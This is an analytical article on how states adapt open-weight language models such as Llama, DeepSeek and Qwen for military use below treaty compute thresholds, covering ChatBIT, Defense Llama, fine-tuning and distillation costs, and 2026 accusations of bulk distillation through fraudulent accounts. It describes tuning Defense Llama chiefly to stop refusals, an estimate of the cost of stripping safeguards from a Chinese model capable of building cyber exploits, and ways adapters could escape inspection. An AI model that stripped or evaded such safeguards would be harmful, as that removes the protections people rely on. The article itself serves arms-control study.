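# Undisclosed military adaptation of frontier AI models below treaty compute thresholds

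## What a compute threshold covers and what it misses

Undisclosed military adaptation occurs when a state converts a general-purpose AI model to military use without telling other states or any treaty body. It matters for arms control because several proposed AI treaties would apply to any model, civilian or military, whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Building such a model takes months and a very large data centre. Adapting a finished model takes a small fraction of the computation used to train it, and running it unchanged takes no further training. A treaty body that counted only the original training would learn that the model exists but might learn nothing about what a ministry of defence later did with it.

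### Training, weights and FLOP

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The developer's computers pass text through the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word, measure the error in each prediction of the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Pre-training is the long first stage, which uses a broad mass of text. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and train it further. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that the file is small enough that moving or stealing it would be hard to detect.

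Training computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

A simple formula gives the total for most language models:

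training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token: two to pass the token through the model and four to work out how to change the parameter. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. They estimate that its pre-training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

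An outsider who does not know the model's design can estimate the same quantity from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the length of the run and the share of peak speed the chips reached. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they ran at 40 per cent of peak, the run would have lasted a little over two months. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates, the results differed on average by a factor of about 1.4, which is small given that thresholds are set at powers of ten.

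### Why regulators count computation

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law or treaty applies to a model. A model above the threshold is a covered model, and it becomes a declared model once its developer or state reports it to the treaty body. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

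Regulators care about a model's capability and use computation as a stand-in for it. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capability directly, but that nobody can confidently predict it before training. Using computation instead relies on scaling laws, the pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink fairly smoothly as developers use more computation, data and parameters. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models that show this pattern clearly. Particular skills improve less smoothly. Small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could barely add or multiply, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

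A compute threshold can also be applied before training, whereas capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. A developer has to reserve chips and money in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer could be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins.

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow chips from these few factories to the data centres that install them, whereas data and algorithms pass through no comparable bottleneck.

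Even so, computation is not a good measure of danger. Some specialised scientific models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, needed very little of it. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year, according to the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models over time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that no existing regime had an independent technical means of checking the training totals that developers report. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* concludes that a threshold should be used as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, with other tools used to judge their risk. This is sensible, but it leaves open how long the scrutiny lasts.

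### Purpose-blind jurisdiction

Most arms control treaties cover a specific weapon, but a compute threshold gives a treaty body what can be called purpose-blind jurisdiction, meaning authority based on a measurable quantity, such as training compute, whether the purpose is civilian or military. The training limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues work this way, binding each state and every entity within its jurisdiction, including its armed forces. Sensitive military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors on site, but the treaty body would still have to satisfy itself that no prohibited training took place there.

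A compute threshold spares inspectors from having to sort military models from civilian ones. A treaty on "military AI" would require them to do so, and Hickey argues that they would struggle, using two concepts from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military uses of a technology, and integration is how widely and deeply both sectors have adopted it. Monitoring is hardest when distinguishability is low and integration is high, because inspectors must then look very closely to learn anything, and a close look exposes military vulnerabilities. General-purpose models fit that description. For example, a model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could summarise intelligence reports.

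Counting computation limits what a state must disclose. The state has to show how many chips it ran and for how long, but not what the model is for. This protection is only partial, since *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that dual-use facilities hold sensitive information even when their owners comply fully with a treaty.

Because a compute threshold applies regardless of a model's purpose, it also removes the incentive to relabel military projects. Under a rule against military models, a government could call its project a logistics assistant or a research tool. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear energy, where power reactors commonly run on low-enriched uranium and weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can infer something about intent from enrichment levels. The paper argues that AI has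 no such marker and that a restriction on military AI alone is "structurally impossible".

Military and civilian AI are easier to tell apart in finished systems than during pre-training. Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms and low to medium for computing power, but medium for the software built around a model and high for the military hardware connected to it. The data used in later specialised training are also a better guide to the user's aims than the vast, general data used in pre-training. A treaty body therefore loses little by ignoring purpose during pre-training, when a compute threshold applies. But most of what makes a general-purpose model military happens later, after the threshold has been applied.

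### Gaining military value after training

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In Hickey's example, an intelligence service might fine-tune a general object-recognition model on satellite images and sensor readings so that it learns to notice an adversary's missile movements. This takes far less compute than pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's main round of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B took 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1 per cent of pre-training; at 40 per cent of peak speed, a thousand of the same chips would finish it in about ten days. A later round of tuning by the Allen Institute for AI, meant to bring the same model's answers closer to human preferences, took only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Researchers generally hold that fine-tuning does little for a model's general abilities,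 according to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. But it can greatly improve performance on narrow tasks, which may be all that an armed force with one job in mind needs.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights and its own training compute total, which is usually much smaller. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold reduction in training compute from distillation, so a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match a model that would otherwise have needed 10²⁵. Some forms of distillation require only the teacher's answers, which a customer can collect without having the teacher's weights. An auditor who examines the student's training data may be unable to tell whether a model generated it, or which one.

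Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. A user can apply more of it to a hard problem by letting the model reason longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can usually make up for using about 100 times less training compute. The same techniques can make a declared model more capable than it was when evaluators tested it. A user can also run many copies at once, which helps with work such as sifting intercepted messages. Inference compute adds up slowly. At two operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 405B would have to process about 12 trillion tokens to use 10²⁵ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the existing threshold regimes attach no obligation to inference, so no regulator would see that total.

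### Three situations that are often confused

Discussions of "loopholes" in compute thresholds tend to run together three situations that call for different remedies.

| Situation | Example | What a count of training FLOP records |
|---|---|---|
| Staying under the threshold from the start | A developer builds a capable model in steps, none of which crosses the line | Nothing, unless the rules add the steps together |
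| Modifying a declared model | An army fine-tunes a declared model on its own sensor data | The original training; the extra training only if the rules ask for it |
| Using a declared model unmodified | An intelligence service runs a declared model on classified reports | The original training only |

Whether a model stays under a compute threshold depends on which training compute is counted. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who has a model just below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer gives the existing model another large round of training, which also stays below the threshold when counted alone. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators add fine-tuning compute to the total once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, a figure based on evidence that fine-tuning on about that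 scale begins to raise general performance measurably.

Counting compute more accurately does much less to catch modifications of a declared model. The original already exceeds the threshold, so adding 1 per cent to its total doesn't change its status. The important questions are whether the new version inherits the original's obligations and whether anyone outside the state that made it knows it exists. Such a version is a derivative, meaning a model made from a covered model by copying, fine-tuning, merging with another model, or distillation. Fine-tuning on the scale of Llama 3's would fall far below the 15 per cent mark, and also below the 20 per cent of total training compute under which Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from detailed tracking. Both cut-offs suit a regulator who wants to find the most capable models in general, but both could miss a small change that adapts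 a model for military use.

Using a model unmodified involves no new training to count, so a treaty body would have to know something about how the model is used. Scher and colleagues concede that verifying whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Their draft concentrates on training partly for that reason. It aims to prevent superintelligence, so it does not set out to police ordinary military use. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring or controlling models in use. Fifteen already had commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, which is the kind of actor a treaty on military AI has to consider.

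Undisclosed military adaptation means either modifying a declared model for military use or using it unmodified. In both cases, the state may have reported the model's training honestly without telling the treaty body anything of military interest. To learn more, the treaty body would need reports on derivatives. It would also need custody of the weights, which means knowing and controlling where every copy is and who can access it. It might also need records of how the model is used, which are close to records of its purpose. It is an open question whether the treaty body's authority must extend to a model's derivatives, copies and uses, and whether it could then still ignore what the model is for.

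## Llama models fine-tuned for Chinese and American military use

In the first four days of November 2024, the public learned of two military versions of Llama, the family of language models whose weights Meta publishes for download. Researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had made ChatBIT, and the American contractor Scale AI had made Defense Llama. They came to light because the Chinese researchers had published an academic paper and Scale AI was advertising a product, not because of a reporting rule.

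### ChatBIT

ChatBIT answers questions for analysts of open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material). In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain that general language models invented too many facts for this work, so they built ChatBIT by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects collected online. Two of the paper's six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

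The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that others had fine-tuned from the same base model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model tuned on military dialogues can gain points just by picking up the expected phrasing. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes a more informative example from the paper, in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but the example covers only one question.

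The paper dates from June 2024 and became widely known when Reuters reported on it on 1 November. The Reuters report, reprinted in Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), identifies the base model as Llama 2 13B, but the paper lists LLaMA-13B. Cheung writes that the base model was trained on one trillion tokens, which fits the first Llama generation of February 2023. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its pre-training took about 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Llama 2 13B, with twice the training data, would also have been well below that limit. No current or proposed threshold discussed so far would therefore have covered the base model used in the best-known case of military adaptation.

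Nobody outside China has shown that ChatBIT entered service, and the paper doesn't state whether it did. Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities. Its developers wrote that they would later explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

Meta's licence at the time prohibited military use and espionage. The company's director of public policy told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised, and a spokesperson called the role of one "outdated" model irrelevant given China's own spending on AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is accurate, but almost any fine-tuning dataset is small by that measure. ChatBIT's makers did not need trillions of tokens because Meta had already pretrained the model. Meta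 also had few ways to enforce its licence, since anyone could download the weights.

### Meta's change of policy and Defense Llama

On 4 November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security*, Clegg (2024) listed Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners, and wrote that Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Fortune (2024) noted that the published licence still prohibited military applications. Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*).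 Kaplan presents it as an advantage that governments can fine-tune Llama on their own secret data and run it on classified systems without sending anything to an outside AI company. Meta would therefore have little to report if a treaty body asked what those governments had made.

Defense Llama, which is based on Llama 3, came out on the day of Meta's first announcement. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) lists military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy as training data but does not give the amount. Scale AI says the model's purposes include planning military or intelligence operations and working out how an adversary might attack a base.

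The tuning was mainly meant to stop the model from refusing questions. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of federal delivery, said that commercial models refused questions about warfare even from approved officials on secure networks. An officer on an exercise might get a reply advising a diplomatic solution. Scale AI first trained the model on example answers, then used human feedback to give it the tone of an intelligence report. In a demonstration, another commercial model refused to describe Iran's tactics against coalition forces, while Defense Llama answered in several paragraphs.

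Tadross said that some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces, already had access on certain networks, but he would not name the networks or the units. His statement is better evidence of use than exists for ChatBIT, though it comes from the seller and is little evidence of the model's quality. The Intercept (2024) showed munitions specialists an advertised exchange in which Defense Llama recommended bombs for destroying a building. They found factual errors in the answer and judged it useless, and a retired Air Force targeting officer said no American targeting cell would rely on such a tool. Scale AI replied that the exchange was a hypothetical website example, and did not answer when asked whether customers used the model that way.

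Scale AI has not published the size of Defense Llama. Meta first released Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 7 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. Only the larger model exceeds the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, and both are below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The announcement therefore does not show whether Defense Llama derives from a model that the draft treaty would cover.

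### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese military procurement

Since early 2025, most of the evidence from China has concerned Chinese models that, like Meta's Llama, are open-weight. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen appear most often. A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025 found signs of DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from that year and of Qwen in one. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. Private firms had won most of the contracts, and some pilots had begun.

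The requests cover a wide range of work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information and analyse flight paths, and another for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a training range for cyber operations.

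Later notices show more plainly how the PLA intends to run the models. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026), which summarises a US congressional investigation, reports that an October 2024 notice called for the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network where users could adapt them. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support development with Qwen and DeepSeek. A request in May 2026 required four Chinese model families to work on an internal network with no internet connection, where the original developers cannot see users' questions or any retraining.

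A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted, which may differ from what it received. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The collection contains no classified documents, so it may miss the most important projects. The congressional investigators did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau found Chinese military researchers complaining of unstable outputs and of tests too small to support firm conclusions. The documents establish broad interest and some contracts, but not how much the PLA depends on these models.

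It can be hard to tell whose model a military is using. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B, according to McFaul and Bresnick. The only DeepSeek model of that size at the time was a 70-billion-parameter Llama that the company had fine-tuned on the outputs of its own larger model, R1, so the laboratory was probably asking for a derivative of an American model under a Chinese name. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Those derivatives are much harder to find than a piece of equipment. A model can also be derived from another model's outputs alone. Chinese military researchers have trained domestic systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review published in AsiaOne's *Chinese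 military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's weights in the same way as pre-training, but uses chosen examples. Each example pairs a question with the desired answer, and each adjustment makes that answer slightly more probable. After thousands of examples, the model tends to answer new questions in the same manner. A full update can change every weight and produces a new file as large as the original.

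Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. To a matrix W with d rows and d columns, the trainer adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r is a small number such as 16. In Llama 3 70B, some of the main matrices have 8,192 rows and columns, so each holds about 67 million numbers. With r at 16, B and A together hold about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many, and only these change during training. Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper in describing this method, which lets researchers add military vocabulary without retraining the whole model. The trainer can merge the addition into W or keep it in a small separate file called an adapter. An inspector could therefore confirm that a ministry's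 copy of the original weights was unaltered without learning anything about adapters stored elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers but no examples of good ones. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a scorer rates them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated attempts more likely. People supply the ratings when the aim is a certain tone, as in Scale AI's second stage. A program can rate success at a task by running code to see whether it works or by playing out a decision in a simulator.

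Cheung describes research at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, in which Llama 2 set the broad strategy for electronic jamming in a simulation and separate reinforcement-learning agents handled the rapid adjustments. The combination raised the simulator's reward score by about 25 to 31 per cent. The gain may not carry over to real equipment, but a language model of modest size was enough to produce it.

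### What it costs to tune a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose an armed force fine-tunes a model the size of the larger Llama 3 on one billion tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 books. The formula used for pre-training also applies to a full update:

fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

pre-training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pre-training took 15,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would finish the fine-tuning in about 12 days, and the sixteen that the PLA laboratory requested would take about 18 hours. At three dollars per chip-hour, it would cost less than $900.

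Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. Updating every weight in a 70-billion-parameter model commonly takes about 1.1 terabytes, which includes storing the weights and data on how each one is changing. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes in total. LoRA avoids most of this memory use because the software tracks changes only to the small matrices it adds.

Fine-tuning ChatBIT would have required far less compute. If its 100,000 records averaged 500 tokens each, one training pass over them took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under three hours.

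Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. In the example above, it comes to about 0.007 per cent. To reach the 15 per cent at which they would start counting fine-tuning, the armed force would need 2.25 trillion tokens. They also note that by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, which made it impractical for regulators to track them all. A treaty body would have the same difficulty, and military versions need not appear on any public site.

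### Whether fine-tuning adds ability or redirects it

If fine-tuning only redirects abilities that a model already has, a treaty body could assess the original model and roughly estimate what its derivatives can do. Pistillo and Villalobos cite two studies of models' inner workings to support the view that fine-tuning works this way. One found that fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms, and the other that it usually added only a minimal transformation on top of them. Defense Llama seems to fit this view, because public writing about Iran's missiles and naval forces is plentiful. The model had probably learned this material in pre-training, and the tuning stopped it from refusing to answer.

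There are exceptions. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a finding that a different mix of training exercises, using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the computation needed for pre-training, can drastically improve performance on particular tasks. Their charts include Minerva, a Google model whose mathematics scores rose sharply after further training on mathematical text, which took less than a tenth of the original computation.

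Reinforcement learning has since made the question harder. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised its base model's success rate on an American mathematics competition from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. In July 2025 the American company xAI said that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pre-training, which is too large for a regulator to ignore. Yet *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when allowed one attempt at each problem, but that the base models solved as many problems or more when given many attempts, often hundreds. This suggests that much of the gain came from more reliably finding solutions that the base models could often already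 reach. The experiments used far less computation than the largest commercial runs, so they do not rule out new abilities at that scale.

The distinction matters less to a military user than to a theorist. An analyst who needs one answer gets little from a model that would find it once in two hundred attempts, but a good deal from a tuned version that finds it most of the time. Testing the original model with one attempt per problem would understate what a tuned version could do.

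Pistillo and Villalobos derive their 15 per cent threshold from a scaling law in which a model's average prediction error is proportional to training computation raised to the power −0.15. They treat a 2 per cent fall in error as the smallest reliable improvement. This requires computation to rise by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, and they round the 14.4 per cent increase up to 15. The calculation assumes that the extra computation is spent on general training, so it cannot be used to estimate gains on a single military task.

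How much a state can achieve by redirecting a model also depends on what the original can do. ChatBIT started from a model that is weak by today's standards. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Its abilities were comparable to those of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that removing the Chinese model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Removing them would add no abilities beyond those already in the model Zhipu published.

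## Distillation of American frontier models by Chinese companies

Fine-tuning requires a copy of a model's weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell only the models' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of collecting those answers in bulk to train their own models. OpenAI has made this accusation since early 2025 and Anthropic since February 2026, and three American security agencies made it in September 2026. If these accusations are true, a new model in another country can gain some of a covered model's ability without any weights crossing a border.

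### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, the target at each point in a text is the token that actually comes next. The model's error, or loss, is:

loss = −log q(next token)

Here q is the probability the model gave to that token. Distillation in its original sense replaces the single correct token with the teacher's probabilities, p, for every token in the vocabulary:

loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

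Suppose a text reads "The convoy crossed the" and the next word is "river". In ordinary training, a model learns only that "river" came next. In distillation, a teacher model might give "river" 50 per cent, "bridge" 30 per cent, "border" 15 per cent and "piano" almost nothing, and the student model learns from all of these probabilities. Researchers disagree about why this works so well. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) mentions one explanation, which is that the ratios between the probabilities of the wrong answers also carry information.

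Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can calculate these probabilities for any text. *StatLLaMA* (2026) points out that a customer of a closed query service often cannot. The customer instead sends questions and fine-tunes the student on the written answers, which show only the token sampled at each point, not the full list of probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for training on such answers.

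A student model can still learn a great deal from written answers, especially if they include the reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student scored 3 per cent when trained only on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 per cent when trained on the commercial models' reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, the reasoning raised the score only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16.

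### How much computation distillation saves

If the teacher already exists, distillation takes roughly this much computation:

distillation FLOP ≈ (6 × student parameters × tokens) + (2 × teacher parameters × tokens)

The first part trains the student and the second runs the teacher. DeepSeek provided a well-documented example in January 2025, when it distilled its R1 model into several small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training data at around 4 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so for a student with 7 billion parameters the sums are:

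training the student: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

running the teacher: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 8,000 times the compute needed to generate the teacher's outputs and train the student on them. When the teacher is available only through a paid service, the provider's chips generate the outputs, so that compute isn't included in the customer's total.

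However, Alibaba had already pre-trained the student model, Qwen2.5, on up to 18 trillion tokens. This took a little under 10²⁴ FLOP for the 7-billion-parameter version, about a fifth of R1's total. The student scored 92.8 per cent on MATH, against R1's 97.3, but fell much further behind on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with 49.1 per cent against 71.5. R1 would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, while the student would fall just under it.

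From several such cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computation needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction for one narrow skill can be far larger. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy and warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use. The tenfold allowance that Pistillo and Villalobos recommend to regulators is therefore somewhat cautious for general ability, but may be too small for a military user who needs a model for only one task.

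A student model's capacity limits how much it can learn from a teacher. In the R1 series, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1 per cent on GPQA and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8 per cent. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and found that a better teacher helps only up to a point, after which the student gets worse. They call this the capacity gap. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) examines whether changing the student's computation would help it learn more from strong teachers.

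Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training matches distillation once the student has enough data or computation. Training a teacher just to produce one student is less efficient than training the student directly, so distillation saves computation only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. This condition is met when a company buys answers from a competitor's model. The experiments used the teacher's full output probabilities, so the exact figures may not apply to students that learn from text alone.

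### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said it had traced each campaign to a company with high confidence using technical records, corroborated in some cases by other firms. Its best evidence of intent was that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

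Anthropic published much higher figures in September, at the end of a long report on misuse, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
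| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Anthropic also said that a seventh company, SenseTime, had trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. According to the report, Alibaba used Claude's written reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

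Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to US senators in June. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports the letter's figures as nearly 29 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts between April and June. Most of the 151 million exchanges must therefore have come after that period, or Anthropic had not yet found them when it wrote the letter.

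An exchange also doesn't necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The totals show heavy use of Claude but don't measure how much any model learned from it.

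In April the White House alleged "industrial-scale" distillation, and in July its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

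Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 first appeared in January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, though the advisory doesn't mention any. It also states that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot from the same month mentions Claude Opus models and not Fable.

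### Chinese replies and independent doubts

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published, and Alibaba did not reply to a Chinese newspaper that asked about the June letter. After the joint advisory, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Mao Ning of the foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, but said she had not read the reports in question (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). Neither official addressed the account records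 that Anthropic described. The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is a legitimate method, so the dispute is over permission.

Independent researchers mostly accept that the campaigns took place but doubt that they explain much of Chinese labs' progress. Lambert estimated that the February exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. He also argued that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts rather than from another model's answers. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that the campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, pointing to original work in published Chinese papers.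 *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that answers from frontier models give a student model's reasoning a good start but are far from the main driver of progress at Chinese labs. After Kratsios's accusation in July, several researchers told the South China Morning Post that they had seen no evidence for it (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

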